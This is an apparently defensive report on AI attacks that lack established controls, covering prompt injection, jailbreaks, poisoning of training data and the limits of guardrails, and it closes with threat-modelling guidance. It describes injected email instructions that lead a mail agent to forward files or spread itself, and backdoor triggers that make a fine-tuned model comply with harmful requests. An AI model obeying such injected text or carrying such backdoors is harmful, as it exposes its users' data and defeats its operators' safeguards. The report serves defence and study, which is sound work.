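# Attacks on AI systems that have no established control: why they exist, how they are found, and what to do about them

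## What a security control is, and when an attack has none

A security control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack on a computer system. Passwords, encryption, activity logs and backups are all controls. For most long-known attacks on ordinary software, a team can look up the right control and install it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are harder to protect this way because some attacks on them are public, repeatable and several years old, yet no known measure reliably stops them.

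A threat is a possible source of harm, such as a rival who wants a company's price list. A vulnerability is a weakness that would let the harm happen, such as a file server that accepts any password. An attack is an attempt to use the weakness, as when the rival logs in and copies the list.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists several official definitions of *security control*. In most of them, a control is meant to protect confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the information), integrity (they cannot alter it) and availability (the system works when people need it). One definition covers management and operational measures as well as technical ones, so a rule that staff must follow can be a control, just as software can.

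### Language models, agents and three kinds of attack

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. An application's developer steers the model with written instructions, called the system prompt, which usually come before any text from the user or a document. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as email, files, a browser or code. Ordinary software runs the tool that the model's output selects, then adds the result to the text the model uses for its next prediction.

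Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruitment system that uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. This is "indirect" prompt injection, because the attacker never interacts with the system directly and only writes something it will later read.

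A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce what its developer meant it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who may ask the model to play an unscrupulous character or write the request in a language that the safety training hardly covered. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), points out that in an indirect prompt injection, by contrast, the user is often the victim.

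Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wishes. Developers gather much of their training text from the open web, and some datasets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy a listed address that has lapsed and put new content there. The planted examples might teach the model to drop its restrictions whenever a certain phrase appears, and poisoning a fairly small share of the data may be enough.

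Controls against such attacks can act before, during or after the event. The lapsed web address has a preventive control. The dataset's publisher also publishes a cryptographic hash of each item (a short fingerprint computed from its content), and the developer discards any download whose hash does not match. For agents, David C recommends a detective control, logging what the model reads, writes and does with its tools. An attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right, so a run of failed tool calls can reveal the attempt early. A corrective control repairs the damage. For example, a team that discovers poisoned records in its training data can go back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on those records, and train again from there.

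### SQL injection, an attack with an established control

Some controls deserve more confidence than others. A control is established when people understand why it works, it has withstood attackers who know about it, and practitioners can adopt it as standard. The defence against SQL injection is a good example.

Most programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website has a box for the customer's surname. A careless programmer builds the command by joining pieces of text: a request for all orders under the surname, an opening quotation mark, whatever the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. This works for an ordinary surname. But if the visitor types a quotation mark, the database treats it as the end of the surname and processes the rest of the typed text as part of the command. The visitor can use this to widen the search to every customer, alter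 records, or expose the entire database.

Parameterised queries prevent this attack. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the surname belongs, and the database works out the command's structure from that. The program sends the surname separately, and the database only compares it with the surnames in its records, so a quotation mark in it is just another character to compare. Nobody has to guess what an attacker might type, because no typed value can change the command's structure once the database has worked it out.

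That is a different kind of protection from cleaning the input, which some developers try to do by removing suspicious characters. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes this approach as brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often easy to bypass. It depends on a list of bad inputs, so an attacker can get past it with a single bad input that isn't on the list.

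Adoption was still slow. The Pwnie Awards, a set of security prizes, credit the researcher Rain Forest Puppy with discovering SQL injection in 1998. The NCSC post links to an article that rain.forest.puppy (1998) published on Christmas Day that year in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*. MySQL, a widely used database, gained prepared statements, the feature behind parameterised queries, in 2004. By 2007 some specialists were calling the flaw "unforgivable". Yet David C puts the peak of the attacks at around 2010, and safer defaults spread only after a decade of break-ins. In 2024, CISA and FBI were still urging manufacturers to review their code, because attackers had used SQL injection in a file transfer product to reach thousands of organisations.

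Programmers still write code that is open to SQL injection, decades after they could have stopped, though sources differ on how far the problem has receded. David C writes that SQL injection is now rarely seen in websites. MITRE, a US research organisation, ranks it second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third a year earlier. MITRE compiled the list from the weaknesses behind 39,080 vulnerability records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). David C and MITRE may both be right, since the ranking covers all software, not only websites. The ranking also links only four of the SQL injection records to CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, against 20 for operating system command injection.

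### Five situations that people call "no control"

A control gap is a credible attack on a system where no established control against the attack exists or none is in place. People use "no control" to describe at least five different situations, each with a different remedy. The division into five is a working distinction made for this report and does not come from a standard.

In the simplest case, nobody considered the threat. The recruitment team may have considered that candidates might exaggerate, but not that they might write text addressed to the model. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework for securing AI systems (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), warns that assessors who learned their criteria on traditional software may miss threats specific to AI. David C has similarly noticed that many web security professionals assume prompt injection works like SQL injection. A control may well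 exist in such a case, but no one has looked for it.

In other cases a control exists, but the team did not apply it, or did not apply it everywhere. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes one such case from early 2026. CodeWall, which sells automated security testing, used its own AI agent to attack Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI system. The agent found 22 points of access that required no login, one of which wrote users' searches to the database. Lilli's programmers had parameterised the search values but joined their field names directly into the SQL command. CodeWall reports that the agent took fifteen rounds of probing to get live data out, and that within two hours of starting it could read and change the whole production database. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, so an attacker could also have rewritten the assistant's instructions.

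This is a vendor's account of its own product, and Promptfoo, another AI security company, repeats the central claims only as allegations. Promptfoo does find the technical pattern plausible, because parameters don't protect table and column names the way they protect values. A programmer who must accept a table or column name from outside has to check it against a fixed list of permitted names. The established control therefore has a known limit, and there is a known remedy for the cases it doesn't cover.

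Some attacks have only candidate defences, which are proposed measures that nobody has yet shown to hold against attackers who adapt to them. Prompt injection is one such attack, since an LLM receives instructions and data as one run of text and has no equivalent of the placeholder. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt priority, mark outside text as data, or run a detector over it. These measures can lower the number of successful attacks, but Vassilev and colleagues conclude that current mitigations do not protect fully against all techniques. They also observe that new defences often look very powerful until someone tries an attack that the designers had not foreseen. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. A company that has installed such a product may reasonably keep it, but still has no established control against prompt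 injection.

A control can also work but make the system much less useful. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that an LLM should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. An agent under this rule would lose access to internal files as soon as it opened a stranger's message. This would prevent the stranger from reaching the files through the agent, but it would also prevent the agent from using them to answer a customer's question. Similarly, training a model to resist manipulated inputs may make it less accurate on normal ones. When a team says "there is no control" in this situation, it often means that the team knows of one and has decided that using it would limit the system too much. That can be a sound decision, provided the team records it as a decision.

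The last kind of attack has no known defence. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues on hidden behaviours that someone could plant in a model and that would be undetectable in a strict mathematical sense. It is not settled whether the construction is practical. If it is, a company that received such a model could not find the planted behaviour by inspecting it, however much it spent. It would have to rely on compensating controls, which reduce a risk by another route when the direct control is missing. For instance, it could take models only from suppliers it has reason to trust and limit the harm a model could do.

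The five differ from zero-days, which are flaws that the supplier does not yet know about. Once the supplier learns of such a flaw, it can usually write a patch. The hole in Lilli was of this kind until CodeWall reported it on 1 March 2026. McKinsey was able to close the unprotected access points by the next day because the means of closing them already existed. Prompt injection, by contrast, has had a name since 2022, and security teams regularly report new cases. Each report may lead to a repair of the one system concerned, but no patch has removed the underlying weakness.

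### The mail assistant

The recurring example below is an invented mail assistant at a medium-sized company, and nothing that happens to it counts as evidence. The assistant is an agent built on an LLM from an outside supplier. It reads an employee's incoming mail, including mail from outside the company, searches the company files that the employee may open, and sends mail in the employee's name. When a customer writes to ask when an order will ship, the assistant finds the delivery schedule and replies within a minute.

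Anyone who knows the employee's address can get text to the model by sending an email. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker's message might instruct a model built into an email client to forward certain emails to the attacker, or to send copies of the malicious message to everyone in the user's contact list, so that the attack spreads by itself. The mail assistant is vulnerable to both attacks, and because it can search files, it could also attach documents that were never in the mailbox.

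The kind of gap the company has depends on what it has done so far. If its developers thought about spam and viruses but never about instructions addressed to the model, they have not considered the threat. If they have bought a filter that looks for injected instructions, they have a candidate defence. They could also bar the assistant from all outside mail, which would keep strangers' messages away from the model, but the customer would have to wait for a person to reply. The risk that remains after the company applies its chosen controls is its residual risk, and someone in the company has to decide whether to accept it.

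## Why some attacks on AI systems have no reliable control

Prompt injection and data poisoning lack an established control for different reasons. Prompt injection works because nothing forces an LLM to treat an outsider's text only as data, so anything the model reads can affect what it does. In data poisoning, the harmful text is in a training set too large for anyone to inspect.

### One sequence of tokens

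When a customer emails about an order, the mail assistant's software builds a prompt for the model. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the employee's request (for example, to answer today's mail), then the customer's email and any file the assistant has looked up. The software joins these parts and splits the result into tokens, so the model receives a single sequence.

The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) starts from the fact that the model uses one embedding table for all text, so the word "send" gets the same numbers in the system prompt as in a stranger's email. The model then uses attention to recompute the numbers at each position as a weighted sum over the text so far, which includes both the developer's words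 and the stranger's. After many layers of this, the model predicts the next token. If the predicted tokens form a command to send a file, ordinary software sends it.

Developers label the parts, for instance with markers before and after the email, but these labels are text in the same sequence. Training may have taught the model to take them into account, but doesn't guarantee that it will, and an attacker can forge some labels. An LLM has no equivalent of the placeholder in a parameterised query, because all the text together determines what it does.

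Pant and colleagues ask how well anyone could tell trusted text from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal numbers. If both kinds are equally common, the best possible guesser has an error rate of ½ × (1 − d), where d is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical patterns and 1 when their patterns never overlap. At d = 0.98, the guesser still makes one mistake in a hundred. The patterns for single tokens certainly overlap, since developers and strangers use the same vocabulary. The researchers assume, but do not prove, that the patterns also overlap in the deeper layers, where context has changed the numbers. Their preprint therefore shows that the design doesn't guarantee separation, but leaves open how close training could come to it in those layers, which a defender would want to know.

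Even a perfect record of who wrote what would not be enough to determine which instructions the assistant should follow. A customer who writes "please send me the delivery schedule" is giving an instruction, and the company wants the assistant to act on it. If outside text could never influence the assistant, it could not answer mail. The assistant has to judge from the meaning of each request whether the employee would approve it.

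### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers compare prompt injection with another old problem, the confused deputy, instead of thinking of it as a relative of SQL injection. The deputy is a program with more privileges than the person making a request, and it is confused when that person gets it to use those privileges on their behalf.

Suppose a company's reporting program has permission to write to every folder, including the one with the billing file. A clerk who has no access to billing asks the program for a report and gives the billing file's name as the place to save it. The operating system checks the program's permissions rather than the clerk's, so it lets the program overwrite the billing file.

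The usual fix is to make the program use the clerk's permissions when it acts for the clerk. The program can check that the clerk is allowed to write to that file before saving anything. Alternatively, it can require the clerk to open the file and pass it over already open, which only someone with access can do.

The mail assistant has no reliable way to tell whose instructions it is following. When the model outputs a command to send the price list to some address, nothing in the command shows whether it came from the employee's request or from a sentence in a stranger's email. Once attention has mixed the two, the command may not have a single source. The software checks that the employee may read the price list, and sends it. This is why David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues, without claiming proof, that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate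 prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. Designers can still partly address the problem outside the model by limiting what the assistant may do once it has read a stranger's text.

### Vassilev's proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes a stronger claim. In June 2026, NIST announced the paper as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. "Guardrails" here means every policy, filter and monitoring mechanism that an operator uses to keep an AI system within its rules. Apostol Vassilev is a NIST scientist and the first author on its catalogue of attacks, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his paper in May 2026.

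The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. He initially assumes that prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited. He also treats every guardrail as a "checker", which receives a statement with a proposed proof and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The argument has four steps.

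1. The operator's policy blocks infinitely many prompts. If there were a longest one, an attacker could put a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it and get a longer one.
2. Pick a number n, and take the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
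3. Now write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first. When the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, the program outputs that prompt and stops. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits. For n = 1,000,000 that is 20 bits. When n is large, the whole search program is far shorter than n bits.
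4. If the search ever succeeded, a short program would have output a prompt that, according to the checker, no short program can output. The checker accepts only truths, so the search can never succeed. Some true statements about blocked prompts are therefore beyond the checker's power to verify.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. He also gives a version of the theorem for real models, which accept only prompts up to a fixed length.

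### How far the proof reaches

No published rebuttal seems to have appeared, but the proof has a gap between the fourth step and the conclusion. The checker cannot verify a statement about the length of the programs that output a prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. Suppose the policy blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb". It blocks infinitely many prompts, all four steps hold, and the theorem is true, yet a one-line filter catches every prompt the policy forbids. An argument that real guardrails must fail has to rest instead on how hard it is to define and recognise a harmful request.

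The version for real models has a further weakness. If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and an operator could in principle list all the forbidden ones. Vassilev points out that no organisation has the resources to check every string that fits in a modern model's input. But that obstacle comes from the number of possible strings and doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems.

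In the preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a more secure argument. They consider a guard that inspects a model's outputs, and assume that the model could produce any string. A guard that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one can exist only if some algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids any given output, because the guard would itself be such an algorithm. One exists for a policy that forbids the word "bomb", but not for a policy that forbids programs that would do damage when run, because no general procedure can predict what every program will eventually do. Every guard for the second kind of policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, someone could list them as exceptions, and the guard and list together would form the algorithm that cannot exist.

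Their result shows that no guard can always block what is harmful and allow what is harmless. A guard can still stop everything harmful by blocking everything, just as a mail assistant that ignores all mail is safe from injection. NIST's summary of Vassilev's proof leaves out the condition that the guard must also allow what is harmless, and without it the claim is too strong.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) also describes a tradeoff between usefulness and safety. It proves that a "wrapper", which rewrites prompts before the model receives them, cannot treat similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe all at once. The theorem's scope is narrow, and it doesn't cover a filter that passes one prompt and refuses a nearly identical one, because such a filter doesn't treat similar prompts similarly.

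None of these results shows that a bypass is easy to find. Amer and colleagues stress that their result sets no minimum for a guard's average error. Vassilev writes that his proof doesn't give attackers a method, and he recommends continuous searching and updating in the hope of making new attacks too expensive. The NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues cites an earlier theorem that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. This theorem has the same limitation, because a prompt that would take centuries to find is no use to an attacker. Experiments are needed to establish whether real bypasses are easy to find, and the tests that have broken published defences suggest that many are.

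### Rules that check actions

A deterministic safeguard is a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model, whatever the model outputs. Vassilev counts such rules as guardrails, including safety interlocks, approval workflows and policy engines (programs that allow or refuse each action according to written rules). The proof does not establish that an attacker could get past these rules with the right prompt, although classing them as guardrails would imply it.

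Suppose the company lets the mail assistant send mail only to addresses in its customer database. Software checks each recipient's address against the database before the message goes out. Nothing in a stranger's email can change the result of that check, just as no surname can change the structure of a parameterised query. The attacker would have to get an address into the database first, or do whatever harm is possible with the addresses already there.

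Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a rule against a named list of harmful actions if it sees every action before it happens and can stop it. Pant and colleagues likewise exclude external policy engines from their theorem, provided the model does not directly control them.

Enforcing a rule exactly prevents only the harms the rule covers. The assistant could still send one customer's contract to another customer, since both addresses are in the database. The company might prefer a rule that the assistant must never reveal anything confidential, but software can't check that by comparing two strings, because whether a message reveals something confidential depends on what the message means.

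Rules become harder to enforce when the action is to run a program that the model has written. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who must decide from the code alone whether a program will ever "open the safe". One program checks each even number from four upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is true. No gatekeeper can certify that program today, although a monitor would catch it opening the safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a related result, that no algorithm for screening arbitrary programs can block all those with a particular dangerous behaviour and no others.

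Pérez-Acle also measured how often the difficulty arises, using 2.2 million short random programs. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, while a 128-step test missed none at any length. He then wrote programs that look up the gatekeeper's prediction about them and do the opposite. These defeated every gatekeeper except the one that ran the program for the full time allowed, which shows that checks that work almost perfectly on random cases can fail every time against someone who knows how they work.

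### Poisoned training data

Inspection can prevent data poisoning only if someone examines all the training data, and usually nobody can. Vassilev and colleagues note that in most cases no single organisation controls all the data behind a large model, and that few developers publish key details of what they used. Cryptographic hashes can show whether a page changed after its web address lapsed, but not whether it was clean when the dataset's publisher recorded it.

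This would matter less if an attacker had to control a large part of the data. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make the attack harder as training sets grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

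The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

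Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. A behaviour that appears only when a trigger does is called a backdoor.

A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked for every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured the effect by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, and by the end of training the rises were above 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed 0.1 per cent, which would have required roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

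The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team took a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) so that it complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger, or with a phrase that resembled it, the model still refused. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would therefore have little reason to suspect the model.

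The experiments contradict the reassuring idea that a bigger training set dilutes the poison, but they do not show that someone could poison a commercial assistant this way. Gibberish is only a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether a backdoor planted at this stage survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on that as inconclusive. More complex behaviour, such as an agent that misuses its tools in one situation, might need more documents. They also did not test defences such as filtering the data, though the German backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. They point out that the defender has an advantage, because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can then examine both the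 data and the model.

A company that buys a finished model is in a weaker position than its developer. Vassilev and colleagues warn that buyers may not be able to find flaws in a model's parameters as they often can in open-source code. Testing the model may not help either if the company then compresses it. Quantisation, a common form of compression, makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely. The catalogue cites research in which a model appeared harmless at full precision and became harmful after quantisation.

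### The limits that NIST describes

Vassilev and colleagues also describe obstacles that apply to attacks on AI more generally. One is the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which is how well a system performs under attack. Developers can sometimes improve one without harming the other, but eventually any gain in robustness reduces accuracy. In most cases mathematics does not determine the best balance, so the organisation has to choose. If the mail assistant's supplier trained it to ignore anything in an email that looked like an order, it might also ignore customers who politely ask for their delivery schedule. Training for robustness can also make a system's results less fair, according to the catalogue.

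Detecting attacks can be as hard as building a model that withstands them. The catalogue cites a proof by Tramèr that detecting manipulated inputs is equivalent to classifying them correctly despite the manipulation, which is a hard problem. Other researchers have shown that detecting unusual inputs can be impossible when they overlap with normal ones. For example, an injected instruction written in ordinary business English looks much like a legitimate email.

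Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, offers much stronger assurance. Because it is so expensive, engineers in avionics and cryptography use it mainly where regulations require it. According to the catalogue, researchers still have to extend it to the calculations inside AI models and to models as large as today's. For many machine learning tasks, no algorithm with proven security exists, and Vassilev and colleagues call the design of mitigations "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process".

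Models that handle images or sound as well as text are harder to defend. Developers often make a model more robust by training it on examples of attacks, but this may become too expensive as the combinations of text, image and sound multiply. Attackers can also manipulate several kinds of input at once, so a defence that covers only one kind will probably fail.

### Whether better training could be enough

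Some people who accept all this still think a hard boundary may be unnecessary. Better training might make successful attacks so rare, or make them require so many resources, that an organisation could tolerate the risk. The theorems are compatible with this view because none of them sets a minimum for the resources an attack requires or for how often attacks succeed. Vassilev and colleagues note that testing before release can close off many routes, which makes attacks too difficult for some attackers. Vassilev told NIST that the goal is to make finding new exploits require more resources than attackers have.

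The history of buffer overflows partly supports this view. In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies data that the computer ends up running as code. Pant and colleagues recount that containing the problem took about three decades of layered defences, and that no single measure was enough. But one of those layers was a hardware setting that stops the processor from running code in memory meant for data, and LLMs lack a hard boundary of this kind.

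A low failure rate in ordinary use is also weak evidence that a system will withstand an attacker who can try repeatedly. Suppose training reduced the success rate of an injected email to one in a thousand. Someone who sent a thousand such emails to the mail assistant would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. In practice they would not be, because the attacker could learn from each failure and the company might notice the attempts and block the sender. An attack that succeeds may also work on other systems. Vassilev told NIST that once hackers find a weakness in one company's system, it is usually not long before someone exploits it in another system that shares it.

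Amer and colleagues propose a more carefully stated goal for training. Where a rule depends on meaning, an organisation should specify the error rate it will tolerate for a given pattern of use and a given adversary. The acceptable rate depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. If the mail assistant only drafted replies for the employee to read before sending, the company could perhaps accept one successful attack in a thousand. For an assistant that sends company files by itself, the same rate could be reckless.

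## Matching each threat to a control before deployment

To decide how much risk it can tolerate, a company needs to know which attacks could reach its system and what would stop each one. It can work out much of this on paper before deployment. Security engineers call the exercise threat modelling. It can be done in six steps:

1. Draw the data flows. Show where data comes from, which programs handle it, where the system stores it and where it goes.
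2. Mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parties with different privileges.
3. List what an attacker could want.
4. List the threats at each boundary.
5. Name a control for each threat.
6. Record what each control leaves open.

The result is a table with one row per threat. A control gap appears as a row with no control, or with a control that leaves most of the threat unaddressed.

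### Drawing the system

The mail assistant's data flows fit on one page. An email reaches the company's mail server. The assistant's software puts it in a prompt and sends the prompt to the supplier, whose model returns text. If the text contains a command, the software uses the employee's permissions to search the company files or send a message. The software adds any search results to the next prompt, so they go to the supplier too.

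Data crosses a trust boundary at five points:

- A stranger's email enters the company.
- The prompt leaves the company for the supplier.
- The model's output comes back, and the software acts on it.
- The assistant's reply leaves for someone outside.
- Text from the open web enters the supplier's training data.

A team could easily leave out the last boundary, because it is outside the company and the data crossed it before the company bought anything.

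The model reads everything as one sequence, so the team cannot draw a boundary inside it and has to put any checks before the text enters or after the output comes back. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, part of a guide from the software security foundation OWASP, recommends "zero model trust", which means assuming that an attacker can mislead the model or make it leak data. It also warns developers not to make a model responsible for access control. For instance, the file server should refuse the assistant's requests for payroll files regardless of the system prompt.

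For the third step, the OWASP AI Exchange sorts attackers' goals into disclosing, deceiving and disrupting. Someone attacking the mail assistant might want to read the price list, have a false delivery date sent to a customer, or stop the assistant from answering. The guide concentrates on the assets that AI adds to a system, such as training data, model parameters and prompts, and refers readers elsewhere for the rest. The price list is not one of these assets, even though a stranger could reach it through the model, so the company also needs an ordinary threat model of its file server.

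### Listing the threats

Many teams examine each boundary with STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote at Microsoft in 1999. The name comes from the initials of its six categories:

- Spoofing: pretending to be someone else.
- Tampering: changing data or programs without permission.
- Repudiation: denying an action when nobody can prove who took it.
- Information disclosure: revealing data to people who should not have it.
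- Denial of service: making a system unavailable.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining permissions that one should not have.

Where outside mail arrives, a team using STRIDE might list a forged sender under spoofing and a flood of messages under denial of service. Under elevation of privilege, the team should ask whether a stranger could use the employee's permissions. But nothing in STRIDE points to a sentence in an email as a way to do this, since the framework is more than twenty years older than the term "prompt injection". A team that has never heard of the attack may decide that a stranger can't gain those permissions, and cross the threat off its list.

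MITRE ATLAS, a free catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, can supply that knowledge. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. ATLAS groups attackers' methods, called techniques, under the goals they serve, called tactics. It also contains case studies and a list of mitigations, which are measures against the techniques.

*What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, describes a 2020 attack by Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The target was an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model enough times to build a working copy of it, then found inputs that the copy handled wrongly and used them to make the original approve resources it should have denied. The team never touched the model's code, so a threat model that covered only break-ins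 to servers would probably have missed the attack.

The May 2026 release of ATLAS has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders. Including sub-techniques, which are narrower variants, there are about 170 techniques. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives the same total and counts 35 mitigations. With so few mitigations for so many techniques, each mitigation has to be fairly general. These counts don't show how many techniques have no mitigation, but MITRE publishes the catalogue as open data, so a team can count them for the release it uses.

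In September 2025, MITRE ATLAS listed 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025), a total of 112, which was about half again as many as eight months earlier. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026). A team should therefore record on its threat table which release it used, and check later releases for new techniques that apply to its system.

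The September 2025 release also introduced a maturity label for each technique. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one in a test on a realistic system, and a "realized" one in an actual attack. Cunningham and Dotter describe a newer filter on the ATLAS website that lets users sort techniques by this label. This helps a small team decide what to look at first, but the label only shows how much evidence there is for an attack, not whether a defence exists. A team that looked only at realized techniques could also miss an attack that researchers have published but criminals have not yet tried.

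Some attacks cross several boundaries, so a team that checks each boundary separately may miss them. The OWASP AI Exchange adopts Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the attacker can get text to the model, the model can reach sensitive data, and the model can send data out. The mail assistant meets all three by design. To find such attacks, the team can trace each path through the diagram from an untrusted source to something valuable and back out of the system.

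### Naming a control for each threat

The OWASP AI Exchange is more useful than ATLAS for the fifth step because OWASP organised it around controls as well as threats. It recommends conventional security measures, controls on data and models during development, filters on a model's inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limits on the damage a misled model can do. The Exchange's *Input threats* lists measures against attacks through a model's input, including access control, monitoring of use, and rate limits, which cap how many requests someone can make.

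The same page gives an exception: measures that limit access or volume do not help if the attacker can practise on the same model or a similar one. This applies to the mail assistant because its model comes from a commercial supplier. A rate limit would slow down an attacker who sent the assistant hundreds of trial emails, but the attacker could instead open an account with the same supplier, practise there for a week, and then send the company a single email. The practice would be imperfect because the attacker would still have to guess the assistant's system prompt.

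Some entries also list a control's weaknesses, which helps with the sixth step. An older text, OWASP AI Exchange's *Threats through use*, recommends detecting unusual inputs, but notes that people have crafted inputs to bypass such detection. A team that adds this control to its table should also record that weakness.

SAFE-AI, MITRE's framework of April 2025, makes room for such warnings in every row. Kressel and colleagues list about 40 threats and divide an AI system into four elements. The environment is the infrastructure and network, the platform is the application software and operating system, the model is the AI model itself, and the data is what developers use to train and tune it. Where a threat meets an element, the cell contains codes from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the control catalogue that US federal agencies generally use. A last column describes the residual risk.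 These four rows, with the controls' names written out, show how much the entries vary:

| Threat | Environment | Platform | Model | Data | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning | None | None | Supply chain controls and processes (SR-03) | None | Attackers have many routes, some unknown, so an attack may escape monitoring and testing |
| Data poisoning | Boundary protection (SC-07), protection of data in transit (SC-08) | None | Protection of data in transit (SC-08) | Five controls, including system monitoring (SI-04) and input validation (SI-10) | The data used as a baseline for checking may itself be incomplete or unrepresentative |
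| Indirect prompt injection | None | Six controls, including least privilege (AC-06), system monitoring (SI-04) and input validation (SI-10) | None | None | Injected text can come from any uncontrolled source, and the model's logic is hard to inspect |
| Power supply attacks | Emergency power (PE-11) | None | None | None | Little, with proper planning |

Model poisoning and power supply attacks have one control each, but the residual-risk column shows that the remaining risk is very different. A generator keeps a data centre running whether the power fails by accident or sabotage. SR-03, the control for model poisoning, requires an organisation to have a process for dealing with weaknesses in its supply chain. This may lead the organisation to choose better suppliers, but it does not give it a way to recognise a poisoned model.

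Some of the three empty cells for model poisoning reflect how MITRE divided up its table, and aren't evidence that no control exists. SAFE-AI requires a team to address each risk in at least one of the four elements, so a row with one filled cell is complete. In the text beside the row, SAFE-AI recommends controlling access to models and data, testing continually, and recording normal performance, yet the row contains no access control codes. Several of those codes appear in the row for loss of models, which also covers tampering with a model.

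SAFE-AI similarly omits information flow enforcement (AC-04) from its controls for indirect prompt injection, though it lists the control under all four elements for the disclosure of sensitive information. AC-04 governs where data may travel, so it could support a rule that the assistant may send files only to certain addresses. A team that looked up only indirect prompt injection would miss one of the more promising controls.

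Other rows seem to come from a particular project. The row on content manipulation discusses Google's DocumentAI product, and the row on evading a model mentions an "IRS gatekeeper", named after the US tax agency. A company elsewhere would have to adapt these rows.

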